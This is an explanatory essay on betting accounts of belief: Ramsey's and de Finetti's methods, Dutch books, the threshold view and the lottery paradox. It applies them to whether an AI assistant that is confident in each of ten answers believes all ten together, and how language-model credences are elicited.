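# Betting accounts of belief, and whether AI systems can believe several claims jointly

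## What does it mean to define belief by betting?

On a betting account of belief, believing a claim means being disposed to bet on it, or to act as one would if betting on it. Philosophers and statisticians have worked with versions of this idea since the 1920s, mostly to express how sure someone is as a number. The idea works fairly well for a single claim but is harder to apply to several.

Suppose an AI assistant answers ten factual questions, such as the year a bridge opened, the length of a river and the author of a novel. For each answer, it would pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if that answer is right. But it refuses to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar only if all ten answers are right. This isn't obviously foolish, since ten answers give it ten chances to be wrong. Yet "the assistant believes its answers" looks like a statement that should be true or false, and the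 assistant's bets seem to count both for and against it.

### Reading a price as a degree of belief

People believe propositions, and a proposition is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). "Claim" is an everyday word for a proposition. Logicians often treat a claim as the set of all the ways things might be in which it is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* does. The conjunction "A and B" is then the overlap of the sets for A and B, which contains the possibilities in which both are true.

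Belief comes in two forms, outright belief and credence. Outright belief is a yes-or-no state. Sophia, in the same entry, believes outright that Vienna is the capital of Austria. She is also surer of this than she is that Vienna has more people than Budapest, which is a fact about her credences. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means certainty that the claim is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means that it seems as likely true as false.

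Betting accounts use bets to assign these numbers. A unit bet on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. For example, a customer who thinks a certain restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed has a credence of 0.75 that it is open. She therefore expects a one-dollar unit bet on its being open to pay 75 cents on average. If she buys the bet for 70 cents, she expects to gain 5 cents. If she sells it for 80 cents, she also expects to gain 5 cents, because she keeps the 80 cents and owes a dollar only if the restaurant is open. Her betting price is 75 cents, the price at which she is equally willing to buy or sell.

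A betting account finds the price first and defines the credence as that price, rather than working out the price from the credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* says that your degree of belief in a claim is *p* if and only if *p* is the price at which you would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is not.

Selling a bet on a claim amounts to buying a bet against it. Suppose the customer sells the ticket at 75 cents. She gains 75 cents if the restaurant is closed and loses 25 cents if it is open. She would get the same result by paying 25 cents for a unit bet that the restaurant is closed. So, because the definition covers selling as well as buying, an agent with a betting price for a claim already has one for its denial.

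The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares defining belief by betting to weighing. A lump of iron has no number written in it, but we can put a number on its mass by counting the standard kilograms that balance it. Offering bets is like putting the lump on the scale, and the one-pound prize plays the part of the standard kilogram. The comparison shows what the definition is meant to do, but it makes the definition look a little better than it is. Any lump of iron will settle on a balance, whereas a person may refuse to bet at all, or may want more for selling a ticket than she would pay to buy it, and then there is no single price to measure her belief by. The textbook ultimately rejects the literal definition, because sensible people don't always value bets at their average payoff.

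In *Full & Partial Belief*, Genin mentions two simple ways to derive outright belief from credences and thinks both have serious problems. One is to define outright belief as credence 1. On that view, the assistant believes none of its ten answers, since it would pay at most 90 cents for a ticket on any of them. Nobody else believes much either, because a believer would have to be willing to pay a full dollar for a ticket that can never return more than a dollar.

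The other way is the threshold account, also called the Lockean thesis, on which outright belief is credence at or above some fixed level short of certainty. This is the simplest betting account of outright belief, and the logicians van Eijck and Renne (2014) explain its connection to betting in *Belief as Willingness to Bet*. An agent who stakes *p* dollars on a claim for a return of *q* dollars expects to gain *q* times her credence, minus *p*. If she stakes 9 dollars for a return of 10, she expects to come out ahead exactly when her credence is above 0.9. So an agent who goes by average winnings is willing to bet at the odds matching the threshold exactly when her credence is above it. (Van Eijck and Renne require a credence strictly above the threshold. An agent exactly at the threshold expects to break even, and it matters very little whether she counts as believing the claim.) They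 set aside thresholds under one half because these would let an agent believe a claim and its denial at once.

Not everyone accepts that a high credence is enough for belief. Someone with a ticket in a large, fair lottery might have a credence of 0.9999 that she will lose. Some people find it natural to say that she doesn't *believe* she will lose, because she regards the question as open. Yet she believes that her son is at school, and she is less sure of that than of losing. If this description is right, no threshold is correct, because any threshold low enough for her to believe that her son is at school is also low enough for her to believe that she will lose. The intuition isn't universal, and a defender of the threshold account can say that she does believe she will lose.

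### What the state does

The account so far deliberately leaves open what a belief consists of. A functional definition picks out a mental state by the part it plays in the system it belongs to, without specifying what the state is physically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel and may work with magnetic tape or lasers. It is a hard drive because certain inputs put it into states from which, given further inputs, it produces outputs of a certain sort.

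Functionalists usually assign belief several roles. Seeing a red shirt in good light tends to cause the belief that the shirt is red, and reasoning from existing beliefs tends to cause new ones. A belief also tends to produce action when combined with a desire, and assertion when there is reason to be sincere. A betting account keeps only the link with action, leaving out how an agent formed its view and what it says about it. In the opening case, the assistant's ten answers are assertions and its ten purchases are actions, so on a betting account the purchases determine what it believes.

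For Jerry Fodor, by contrast, to believe something is to have a sentence in an inner code that carries the right content and is available for reasoning and planning. On that view, finding out what the assistant believes requires knowing what is going on inside it. On a betting account, it is enough to offer the assistant bets and find out which ones it takes, or would take.

Defining belief by betting avoids an old objection to defining it by behaviour in general, which is that beliefs don't produce any particular behaviour by themselves. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she would rather stay dry. A bet pays a known amount of something the agent is supposed to want, so her choice can be explained by how likely she thinks the claim is. Whether an AI assistant wants the payoff, in any sense, is a separate difficulty. Bets also help with beliefs that nobody ever acts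 on. An American who never travels may believe that there is at least one church in Nice and never do anything about it, but she can still name a price for a bet on it. Bets don't help when someone has a strong reason to hide a belief. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong would refuse to bet on that claim, or would bet against it.

Few people buy tickets on claims, so the definition also has to include acting as one would if betting. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who did most to start this tradition, remarked that in a sense every decision is a bet. Genin's example is the New York subway. A rider who thinks the A train is running express today, skipping stops, will take it to Harlem but will wait for a local to get to the Museum of Natural History. The rider is staking half an hour, rather than money, on the train being express.

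### Three things "it believes all ten" can mean

Closure under conjunction is the principle that whoever believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". It is hard to see how someone could believe that the bridge opened in 1932 and believe that the river is 300 kilometres long, yet not believe both. The frameworks for outright belief covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy go further and require a rational agent to believe everything that follows logically from her beliefs taken together, including their conjunctions. The principle can also be applied repeatedly. If the assistant believes each of its ten answers, one application joins two of them, a second adds a third, and after nine the assistant believes that all ten are right.

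On the threshold account, with the threshold at 0.9, an assistant that believed this would buy the last ticket in the opening case, but the assistant doesn't buy it. The laws of probability allow this pattern because confidence in a whole list can be well below confidence in each item on it.

People might mean different things when they say that the assistant believes its ten answers, so each meaning should have its own name. "Belief in each claim" means that the assistant believes every answer on the list, taken one at a time. If it is asked about any one answer alone, it will bet on that answer.

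Another possibility is a package of bets, in which the assistant buys all ten tickets at once. Willingness to do this is close to belief in each claim, but it isn't the same thing. An agent with only a dollar could buy any one ticket but not all ten, and a cautious agent may be willing to risk 90 cents but not nine dollars. The tickets in a package stay separate, so if one answer is wrong, one ticket is worthless and the other nine still pay.

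Belief in the conjunction is belief in one long claim, that the first answer is right and the second is right and so on down to the tenth. It goes with a single ticket, which is worthless if any of the ten answers is wrong.

Each of these has ordinary uses. Someone who wants to look up one date from the assistant's list needs only belief in each claim. A quiz team that earns a point for every right answer is in the same position as someone holding the package. But if the ten answers are the digits of a phone number, the caller needs the conjunction, because nine correct digits are not enough.

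In the opening case, then, the assistant believes each claim (if 0.9 is enough) but not the conjunction. We can't tell from the story whether the assistant would take the package, because it considers the tickets one by one.

### Language models, elicitation and instances

Here, a language model is a trained system that takes in a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It produces whole answers by picking a next word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The probability of a word is not a credence in a claim. For example, "Ottawa" may be an unlikely next word after a question about Canada's capital only because the reply is more likely to begin with "The". But a researcher can give one model any number of prompts and collect its responses, including answers, numbers and choices among bets. In *Beliefs and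 Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts for each of 500 cases in each of three fields. In one field, medicine, the cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease.

An elicitation is any procedure for drawing out a credence or a belief. The simplest kind is to ask for a number. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a prompt that gives the evidence and asks for the probability of an event as a single number between 0 and 1, without mentioning actions or payoffs. The paper runs the prompt five times per case and averages the replies.

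Another method is to pose a choice and infer the credence from it. The same researchers wrote several versions of one decision, all with the same threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, an insurance version has a premium of 100 and a payout of 400 if the event happens, and a betting version has a stake of 100 and winnings of 300 on top of the stake. An agent that chooses by average payoff should accept either one exactly when its credence in the event is above 0.25. Smolin and Wilder similarly told the model to act if the probability is above 33 percent, or that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting means taking a bet at odds of two to one. These should all amount to the same instruction.

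A model may state one probability and bet according to another, and two views of elicitation differ on what the bet shows. On a strict betting account, the betting price *is* the credence, so there is nothing further for it to measure. Smolin and Wilder treat belief as a hidden quantity that lies behind all the outputs and shows up only imperfectly in any one of them, so a bet is evidence about the belief, as a stated number is. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines a related worry, whether the probability a model states is the one that drives its choices. People misreport their confidence all the time, so one might dismiss a mismatch in a person, but it is hard to dismiss in a model because stated numbers are by far the easiest thing to collect.

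A belief can be attributed either to a trained model or to an instance of it, which is the model together with the particular text in its context window (the stretch of text it can take into account at one time). Smolin and Wilder separate the two because the same trained model can arrive at different degrees of belief depending on what it has already written, for example while reasoning about a case. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, the prompt that asks for a bare probability runs in its own context, so one instance states the probability and another faces the decision.

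The same problem can arise with the ten questions. If a user asks them all in one conversation, each answer is added to the same text, so it makes sense to ask whether the assistant at the end would accept all ten bets, or the single bet on the whole list. If the user starts a new conversation for each question, ten instances each accept one bet, and none of them can see the other nine answers.

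## How well do bets reveal degrees of belief?

We can infer a credence from a price only if the agent values a ticket at its average payoff, and most people don't. Frank Ramsey knew this when he wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926. He thought betting was a basically sound way to measure belief, but he listed three problems with it: an extra pound means less to someone who already has plenty, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change the opinion we want to measure. Many later objections to betting accounts start from these problems.

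### Getting from choices to numbers

Ramsey considered measuring belief by strength of feeling and rejected the idea, since people have hardly any feeling about the things they take for granted. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that the laws of probability would make odd rules for feelings, because they would require us to feel the greatest possible conviction whenever we thought of a logical truth. Ramsey proposed measuring a belief by how far the believer is prepared to act on it.

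Ramsey's method doesn't use money. To measure Anna's credence that a certain bridge opened in 1932, we begin with a coin toss, because she doesn't care for its own sake how the coin lands. (Ramsey would call the claim that it lands heads "ethically neutral".) Anna would rather have a holiday than a bicycle. We let her choose between two bets: the holiday on heads and the bicycle on tails, or the reverse. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think heads as likely as tails, because otherwise she would want the holiday on the likelier side. So her credence in heads is 0.5, and we didn't need to know how much she values either prize to find it.

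We can now use the coin to measure how much she wants things. We set the value of nothing at 0 and the value of the holiday at 100. If she is indifferent between the bicycle for certain and a toss between the holiday and nothing, the bicycle is worth 50. If she is indifferent between a television for certain and a toss between the holiday and the bicycle, the television is worth 75. If she is also indifferent between the television and a gamble that gives her the holiday if the bridge opened in 1932 and nothing if it didn't, her credence that it opened in 1932 is 0.75. In general, if she is indifferent between a prize worth *s* for certain and a gamble that gives a prize worth *b* if a claim is true and one worth *c* if it is false, her credence in the claim is (*s* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*).

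This assumes that Anna has settled preferences among all these prizes and gambles, that those preferences fit together, and that she chooses whatever she expects to bring her the most of what she wants. It also assumes that the holiday is equally good no matter when the bridge opened. Ramsey needs at least one ethically neutral claim to get started. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a theorem of the same kind that doesn't need one.

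The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed a simpler procedure independently of Ramsey, presenting it in lectures in Paris in 1935 and in *La prévision* (1937). (Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, finds only one forerunner of Ramsey's definition of probability as degree of belief, a 1924 book review by Émile Borel.) The agent names a price for each claim. An opponent then decides how large the bet will be and whether the agent has to buy or sell, so she risks having to buy at a price that is too high or sell at one that is too low. De Finetti called prices coherent when no choice of bets guarantees the opponent a profit, and he proved that coherent prices obey the laws of probability. His agent must be willing to price every claim and take either side. She must also value each pound the same whether she is winning or losing, which is close enough to the truth when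 the sums are small.

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived credences and values together from preferences. In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. Each act leads to one outcome if the egg is good and another if it is rotten. Savage starts from the agent's preferences among all acts of this kind and puts seven conditions on them. For instance, she must be able to rank any two acts, and when choosing between them she must ignore any circumstances in which they have the same outcome.

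Savage proved that if a person's preferences meet all seven of his conditions, there is exactly one way of assigning probabilities on which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Her preferences also fix her utilities, the numbers for how much she wants each outcome, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The probabilities come from which claim she would rather have a prize depend on. If she would rather win a holiday if A is true than win it if B is true, she thinks A is more likely. Comparing A with the results of long runs of coin tosses then gives a numerical probability for A.

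The theorem is impressive, but its conditions are hard to meet. The agent must have preferences about acts nobody could perform, such as one that produces a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Prizes must also be equally good in all circumstances, and real prizes often aren't. For example, an economist could be nearly certain that the dollar will become worthless and still pay almost nothing for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does.

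### Prices for a conjunction

Let A be the claim that the bridge opened in 1932 and B the claim that the river is 300 kilometres long. The laws of probability put two limits on an agent's credence in "A and B". It can't be higher than the smaller of her credences in A and in B, because each claim is true in every possibility where both are true. It also can't be lower than the sum of the two credences minus 1. For example, if A is true in 90 of 100 equally likely possibilities and B is true in 90, then each is false in 10. At most 20 possibilities contain a false claim, so both claims are true in at least 80. An agent with coherent credences of 0.9 in A and 0.9 in B therefore has a credence from 0.8 to 0.9 in "A and B". If she regards the claims as independent, it is 0.81.

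A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose money whatever happens. Agents who break either limit are vulnerable to one. Suppose first that an agent prices A at 0.40 and "A and B" too high, at 0.50. An opponent buys a unit bet on A from her for 0.40 and sells her a unit bet on "A and B" for 0.50. Her gains and losses are as follows.

| What is true | Sells A at 0.40 | Buys "A and B" at 0.50 | Total |
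|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.10 |
| A only | −0.60 | −0.50 | −1.10 |
| B only | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| Neither | +0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

She loses at least 0.10 in every case. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives an example with the same fault. Joachim is 60 percent confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 percent confident that she is an astrophysicist. The same pair of trades would cost him at least 0.30.

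A joint price that is too low is harder to spot than Joachim's mistake. Suppose an agent's price is 0.90 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.60 for "A and B". The joint price is below the lower limit of 0.80, so the opponent sells her the two single tickets and buys the joint one from her. Her prices still sound sensible because she is fairly sure of each claim and less sure of both together.

| What is true | Buys A at 0.90 | Buys B at 0.90 | Sells "A and B" at 0.60 | Total |
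|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| A only | +0.10 | −0.90 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| B only | −0.90 | +0.10 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| Neither | −0.90 | −0.90 | +0.60 | −1.20 |

This time she loses at least 0.20. She has paid 1.20 for three bets that together return 1 if at least one of the claims is true and nothing otherwise, which is equivalent to a unit bet on "A or B".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that each bet in a Dutch book has an expected value of zero by the agent's own credences. Only the combination guarantees a loss. An agent with coherent credences who chooses bets by their expected value can't be caught this way. She never expects to lose on any single bet, and the expected value of a set of bets is the sum of their individual expected values, so she doesn't expect to lose on the whole set either. If the set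 lost money in every possible case, she would have to expect a loss.

As far as we know, the assistant with ten answers is coherent too. The lower limit on its credence that all ten claims are true is the sum of the ten credences minus 9, which is zero when each credence is 0.9. The assistant could therefore coherently price the ticket on all ten anywhere from 0 to 90 cents.

### From a sure loss to a fault in belief

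One can prove mathematically that incoherent prices lead to a sure loss. The further conclusion of the Dutch book argument is that incoherent credences are irrational. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides the argument's first premise into two parts. The first is that an agent with credence *p* in a claim ought to pay *p* times the stake for a bet on it. The second, the Package Principle, is that if she ought to pay one price for a first bet and another for a second, she ought to pay the sum for both together.

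The argument in the second table depends on the Package Principle, because the agent loses for certain only if she makes all three trades. The principle is plausible for someone who wants only money and always wants the next pound as much as the last. It fails for other people. Someone with no money who needs £1.70 for the bus home has little use for one ticket that pays 85 pence, but two may get her home.

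It is also unclear why losing money should count against a belief. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a hypothetical Frenchman who rewards people for incoherent credences. His rewards might make such credences profitable but wouldn't make them rational. So it is hard to see why a cunning opponent who can win money from people with such credences should make them irrational.

The textbook's answer is to imagine a double of the agent who has exactly the same beliefs but wants only money, values every pound equally, and always chooses what she expects to be best. If the agent's beliefs are rational, so are the double's, because we can judge whether people's beliefs are reasonable without knowing what they want. Yet the double will accept bets that are certain to lose her money, which is all she wants. If neither her desires nor her way of choosing is at fault, her beliefs must be,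 and the agent has the same beliefs. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* rejects all arguments that judge credences by the choices they lead to.

For conjunctions, the conclusion doesn't depend much on that dispute. Joachim is mistaken even if nobody offers him a bet, because Sarah can't be an astrophysicist and an activist without being an astrophysicist. The lower limit also follows from counting possibilities. The bets make these mistakes vivid and quantify them, but we could have found them without the bets.

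### When the price is wrong

Bets can be used to define credence or to measure it. If they measure it, a betting price can be too high or too low, and we can try to correct the error. Elliott reads Ramsey as proposing a measurement. The objections below are much more serious for the view that bets define credence.

The most familiar problem with measuring belief by bets is that money is not utility. Daniel Bernoulli, the eighteenth-century mathematician, suggested that the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so each doubling of your money adds the same value. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* applies this to someone who owns £1 and has a credence of 0.5 in rain. On Bernoulli's formula, she should pay at most about 38 pence for a bet that returns £1 if it rains, even though its expected return is 50 pence, and she should want at least about 62 pence to sell one. So she has no single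 betting price, and neither price matches her credence.

One reply is to keep the stakes small compared with what the agent owns. If she has £1,000, the same formula puts both prices within about a hundredth of a penny of 50 pence. But people may not think carefully about bets that matter so little to them. The other reply is to measure her desires along with her beliefs, as Ramsey and Savage do. This removes the problem with money but brings back their long list of assumptions.

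Risk aversion overlaps with this, since someone for whom each extra pound matters less than the last will avoid large gambles. But some people also dislike uncertainty itself. To allow for this, we can offer Anna a choice between a prize if the bridge opened in 1932 and the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn of a hundred balls. We then change the number of red balls until she doesn't mind which option she gets. Both options give her either the same prize or nothing, so a general dislike of risk should affect them equally. If she is indifferent at 75 red balls, her credence is 0.75.

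Bets reveal degrees of belief less well in people who prefer to bet on odds they know. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, yet would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". For an agent who goes by expected utility, the first preference requires a higher credence in red than in black, and the second requires the reverse, so no set of credences explains both. Even if these people are irrational, as a follower of Savage can claim, that doesn't tell us what their credences are.

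Bets can also change the beliefs they measure. The textbook's author is confident that he won't buy any bets today, but he would be foolish to pay even 10 pence for a unit bet on this, because buying the bet would make the claim false. More commonly, when a stranger offers good odds against a horse, the offer is a reason to think he knows something about the horse's chances.

One way to keep a stranger's offer from giving the agent new information is to do without an opponent. In his later work, de Finetti preferred to have the agent state a number *x* and pay a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the claim is true and *x*² if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects an average penalty of 0.21 if she states 0.7, and 0.25 if she states either 0.5 or 0.9, so she does best by stating her actual credence. This method doesn't help with claims about the agent's own betting, so we would have to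 find out her credence in those some other way.

Some bets can never be settled. A sensible person would pay nothing for a ticket that pays out only if Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday, because no one will ever find out whether he did. She would also pay nothing for a ticket that pays out only if he didn't. If we took these prices as her degrees of belief, she would have credence 0 in both the claim and its denial, though she may well think it quite likely that he sneezed. We could instead ask what she would pay if an infallible judge were going to announce the answer tomorrow. This works for the sneeze but not for the claim that nobody will ever know whether Caesar sneezed, because the judge's announcement would make that claim false. We could also restrict the account to claims that someone can check, but people have opinions about many claims that no one can check.

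Finally, an agent may have credences but no inclination to bet. In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who thinks some things are likelier than others but has no preferences, so no offer would lead him to bet. A defender of the betting account can ask what the monk would pay if he cared about money. But if we hold his credences fixed while we imagine him wanting money, we have already granted that he has credences independently of any betting prices. If we let his credences change along with his desires, the imagined prices don't measure the credences he actually has. The same difficulty arises for any system that may not want the payoff, including a language model.

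This seems decisive against the betting definition of credence. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat credence as a basic concept, connected to betting and to much else, and stop trying to define it in other terms. The monk is not a serious problem for using bets to measure credence, since a good method of measurement doesn't have to work on everybody.

### Betting as one disposition among many

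Like betting accounts, Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) treats belief as a matter of dispositions, but it includes many more of them. To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match, well enough, a cluster of dispositions that we associate with that belief. Some are dispositions to behave in certain ways, such as going to the fridge when you want a beer or telling a guest that there is some. Others are dispositions to have experiences, such as surprise at finding the fridge empty, or to think in certain ways, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Readiness to bet that there is beer in the fridge would be one more behavioral disposition.

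Schwitzgebel holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief, so a refusal to bet doesn't by itself settle whether someone believes a claim. The answer depends on why the disposition fails to show. Joe may know he has beer but be too stingy to offer it, or keep quiet because his voice would set off a bomb. These reasons excuse him, and we still say that he believes there is beer. But if a guest asks for one and Joe says he has none, and he isn't lying and hasn't misunderstood, we conclude that he doesn't realize the beer is there. The account treats the monk the same way. His lack of desire excuses him from betting, and he may still be surprised when something he thought unlikely happens.

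Schwitzgebel admits that this makes belief vague. How closely someone must match the cluster, and in which respects, depends on the context and on the judgment of whoever is describing them. He counts the vagueness as an advantage because people sometimes half-believe things, for example when they are slowly forgetting them or deceiving themselves.

Half-believing in this sense is different from having a credence of 0.5. Someone who watches a fair coin being tossed has a credence of 0.5 in heads and may have every disposition that goes with it. Someone who is forgetting a colleague's name might bet on it at nine to one when a form prompts her, but fail to recall it when she meets him in the corridor. Despite those odds, it would be misleading to say without qualification that she believes that is his name. Schwitzgebel's account can describe her better than a betting account can, but it doesn't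 supply a number, and we need numbers to check whether her beliefs about several claims fit together.

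## Does willingness to bet on each claim carry over to all of them together?

On the threshold account, willingness to bet on each claim doesn't carry over to all of them together. In an example from van Eijck and Renne, three horses race, exactly one will win, and each has the same chance. Suppose the threshold is one half, so that an agent believes whatever she thinks more likely than not. Her credence that the first horse will lose is 2/3, so she believes it will lose, and she believes the same about the second. But both can lose only if the third horse wins, and her credence in that is 1/3. She will therefore bet at even odds against each of the first two horses, but not that both will lose.

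Raising the threshold doesn't help. Suppose it is 0.9, and the race has a favourite with a 0.88 chance of winning and two outsiders with a 0.06 chance each. The agent's credence that a given outsider will lose is 0.94, so she believes that each will lose. But her credence that both will lose is only 0.88, so she doesn't believe that. Van Eijck and Renne describe a race like this for every threshold between 0 and 1.

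### What a believer can still infer

Their paper works out which of the usual principles about belief still hold. It uses K for certainty, or credence 1, and B for belief, or credence above a threshold *c*. They read K as knowledge, but the proofs are only about probability. In the table, X and Y are claims, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The last column applies to thresholds of at least one half and less than 1.

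| Principle | In symbols | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is certain of X believes X | KX → BX | Yes |
| Nobody believes a contradiction | ¬B(X ∧ ¬X) | Yes |
| Whoever believes X doesn't believe its denial | BX → ¬B¬X | Yes |
| Whoever believes X, and is certain that X implies Y, believes Y | (BX ∧ K(X → Y)) → BY | Yes |
| Whoever believes "X and Y" believes X and believes Y | B(X ∧ Y) → (BX ∧ BY) | Yes |
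| Whoever is certain of X and believes Y believes "X and Y" | (KX ∧ BY) → B(X ∧ Y) | Yes |
| Whoever believes X and believes Y believes "X and Y" | (BX ∧ BY) → B(X ∧ Y) | No |
| Whoever believes X, and believes that X implies Y, believes Y | (BX ∧ B(X → Y)) → BY | No |

The agent can draw conclusions from one uncertain belief without losing confidence. If X implies Y, then Y is true in every possibility where X is true, so her credence in Y is at least as high as her credence in X. Adding a premise she is certain of doesn't lower her credence, because it rules out nothing she thought possible. When she combines two uncertain beliefs, however, they may be false in different possibilities. All of those possibilities count against the combination, so her credence in it can be lower than her credence in either belief.

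The last row matters more in practice than it might seem, because without closure under conjunction the agent also can't rely on ordinary two-step reasoning, at least when both steps are uncertain. In the race with three equal horses, she believes that the first horse will lose. She also believes that if the first horse loses, the second will win, because this is true unless the third horse wins, and her credence that the third horse won't win is 2/3. Yet she doesn't believe that the second horse will win.

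### Ten claims at 0.95

Suppose the AI assistant with ten answers now has a slightly higher credence of 0.95 in each answer, while the threshold is still 0.9. Suppose also that it regards the answers as independent, so learning that some are right wouldn't change its credence in the others. Its credence in several answers together is then the product of its credences in the individual answers.

For two answers this is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, just over the threshold. For three it is about 0.857. The assistant therefore believes any two of its answers together, but no three. Its credence that all ten are right is about 0.60.

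A package of ten separate tickets at 90 cents each costs 9 dollars and returns 9.50 on average, for an expected gain of 50 cents. The assistant has about a 60 percent chance of getting all ten answers right and making a dollar, and about a 32 percent chance of getting exactly nine right and breaking even, so its chance of at least breaking even is about 91 percent. A single ticket that pays only if all ten answers are right also costs 90 cents, but it returns about 60 cents on average. An assistant that goes by average payoff buys the package and refuses the single ticket.

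The difference grows as the list gets longer. With a hundred independent answers, the package has an expected gain of 5 dollars and about a 99 percent chance of at least breaking even, while a dollar ticket on the whole list is worth less than a cent.

An agent that is willing to bet on each claim separately will also be willing to make all those bets together, provided that it values every dollar equally and can afford them. But it may not be willing to make a single bet that pays only if all the claims are true.

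### How sure is sure enough?

Some lists of claims are safe to conjoin. Working with doubt, meaning 1 minus the agent's credence, helps identify them. The improbability of a conjunction is never more than the sum of the improbabilities of its parts. The logician David Makinson (2012) uses this result, which goes back to George Boole in the nineteenth century, in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*. It extends the lower limit on joint credences from the discussion of betting prices to longer lists.

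Let the threshold be *t*. An agent believes a conjunction if her doubt about it is at most 1 − *t*. If there are *n* claims and she has the same doubt about each, her doubt about the conjunction is at most *n* times that amount. So she is guaranteed to believe the conjunction if her doubt about each claim is at most (1 − *t*)/*n*, or in other words if her credence in each is at least

1 − (1 − *t*)/*n*.

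With a threshold of 0.9, her doubts about the individual claims can total at most 0.1. If they are equal, she needs a credence of 0.95 in each of two claims, 0.99 in each of ten, or 0.999 in each of a hundred. The doubts don't have to be equal, so she can have a credence of 0.92 in one claim if she is nearly certain of the rest.

The condition is strict because it has to cover every way the claims might be connected. If the agent thinks ten claims are independent, a slightly lower credence in each is enough, about 0.9895 instead of 0.99. No credence below 1 is high enough for lists of every length, because even tiny doubts about each claim will together exceed the total doubt allowed if we keep adding claims.

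Makinson concludes that conjunction is a "lossy" rule, like compressing a digital image. Each use can lose only a limited amount of probability, and we can calculate the most that several uses could lose. A reasoner who starts with claims well above the threshold can therefore combine a few of them and stay above it.

### When mistakes come together

The exact loss of confidence depends on how the agent expects mistakes to be distributed across the claims. For two claims, her doubt about the conjunction equals her doubt about the first plus her doubt about the second, minus her credence that both are false. We subtract that credence because the sum counts the cases with two mistakes twice. So if her doubt about each claim stays fixed, the more she expects the mistakes to overlap, the less she doubts the conjunction.

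Suppose the assistant took all ten answers from one almanac, which is either right about everything or wrong about everything. If its credence in each answer is 0.95, its credence in all ten together is also 0.95, and it believes the conjunction. At the other extreme, suppose it knows that at most one of the ten answers is wrong. The 5 percent chances of error for each answer then add up to 50 percent, so its credence that all ten are right is only 0.5. The table compares these cases with the case where the answers are independent, and shows what happens to the package of ten tickets at 90 cents each.

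| How mistakes fall | Credence that all ten are right | Chance that the package at least breaks even | Chance of losing all 9 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never two together | 0.50 | 100% | None |
| Independently | 0.60 | 91% | Less than one in a trillion |
| All together | 0.95 | 95% | 5% |

The expected gain from the package is 50 cents in every row, because it depends only on the ten separate credences. The almanac makes the conjunction believable, but it also makes the package much riskier. When no two answers can be wrong together, the assistant isn't willing to bet on the conjunction at 90 cents, even though it can't lose money on the package.

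Most real lists fall in between. If two of three answers came from the same almanac and the third from an independent source, the assistant's credence in all three is 0.95 × 0.95, again 0.9025. It can believe these three together, though it couldn't believe three independent ones. So we can't tell from an agent's credence in each claim alone whether it believes the conjunction, unless those credences are high enough to meet the condition above.

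### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented the best-known case of failed closure in 1959 and published it in a book in 1961. In a later version, which Makinson quotes, a fair lottery has a million tickets and one prize, so the probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999. If high probability is ever enough for accepting a claim, it seems to be enough here, so it is rational to accept that ticket 1 will lose. The same reasoning applies to every other ticket. By closure under conjunction, it is then rational to accept that every ticket will lose, which contradicts what we already accepted, that one of them will win.

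A higher threshold only means that the lottery needs more tickets. Ten are enough for a threshold of 0.9, and ten thousand for a threshold of 0.9999. The lottery is also an extreme case, because two tickets can't both win and so the player can't be wrong about more than one. The player's doubts about the separate tickets add up to exactly 1, so the player's confidence that all of them will lose is 0.

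In *Varieties of Belief and Probability*, van Eijck gives three ways out of the lottery paradox. One can deny that the player believes her ticket will lose, deny that she may combine her beliefs, or deny that she believes some ticket will win. Van Eijck expects the third to convince hardly anyone. The threshold account takes the second, as did Kyburg, who in 1970 coined the name "conjunctivitis" for the habit of insisting on closure under conjunction everywhere.

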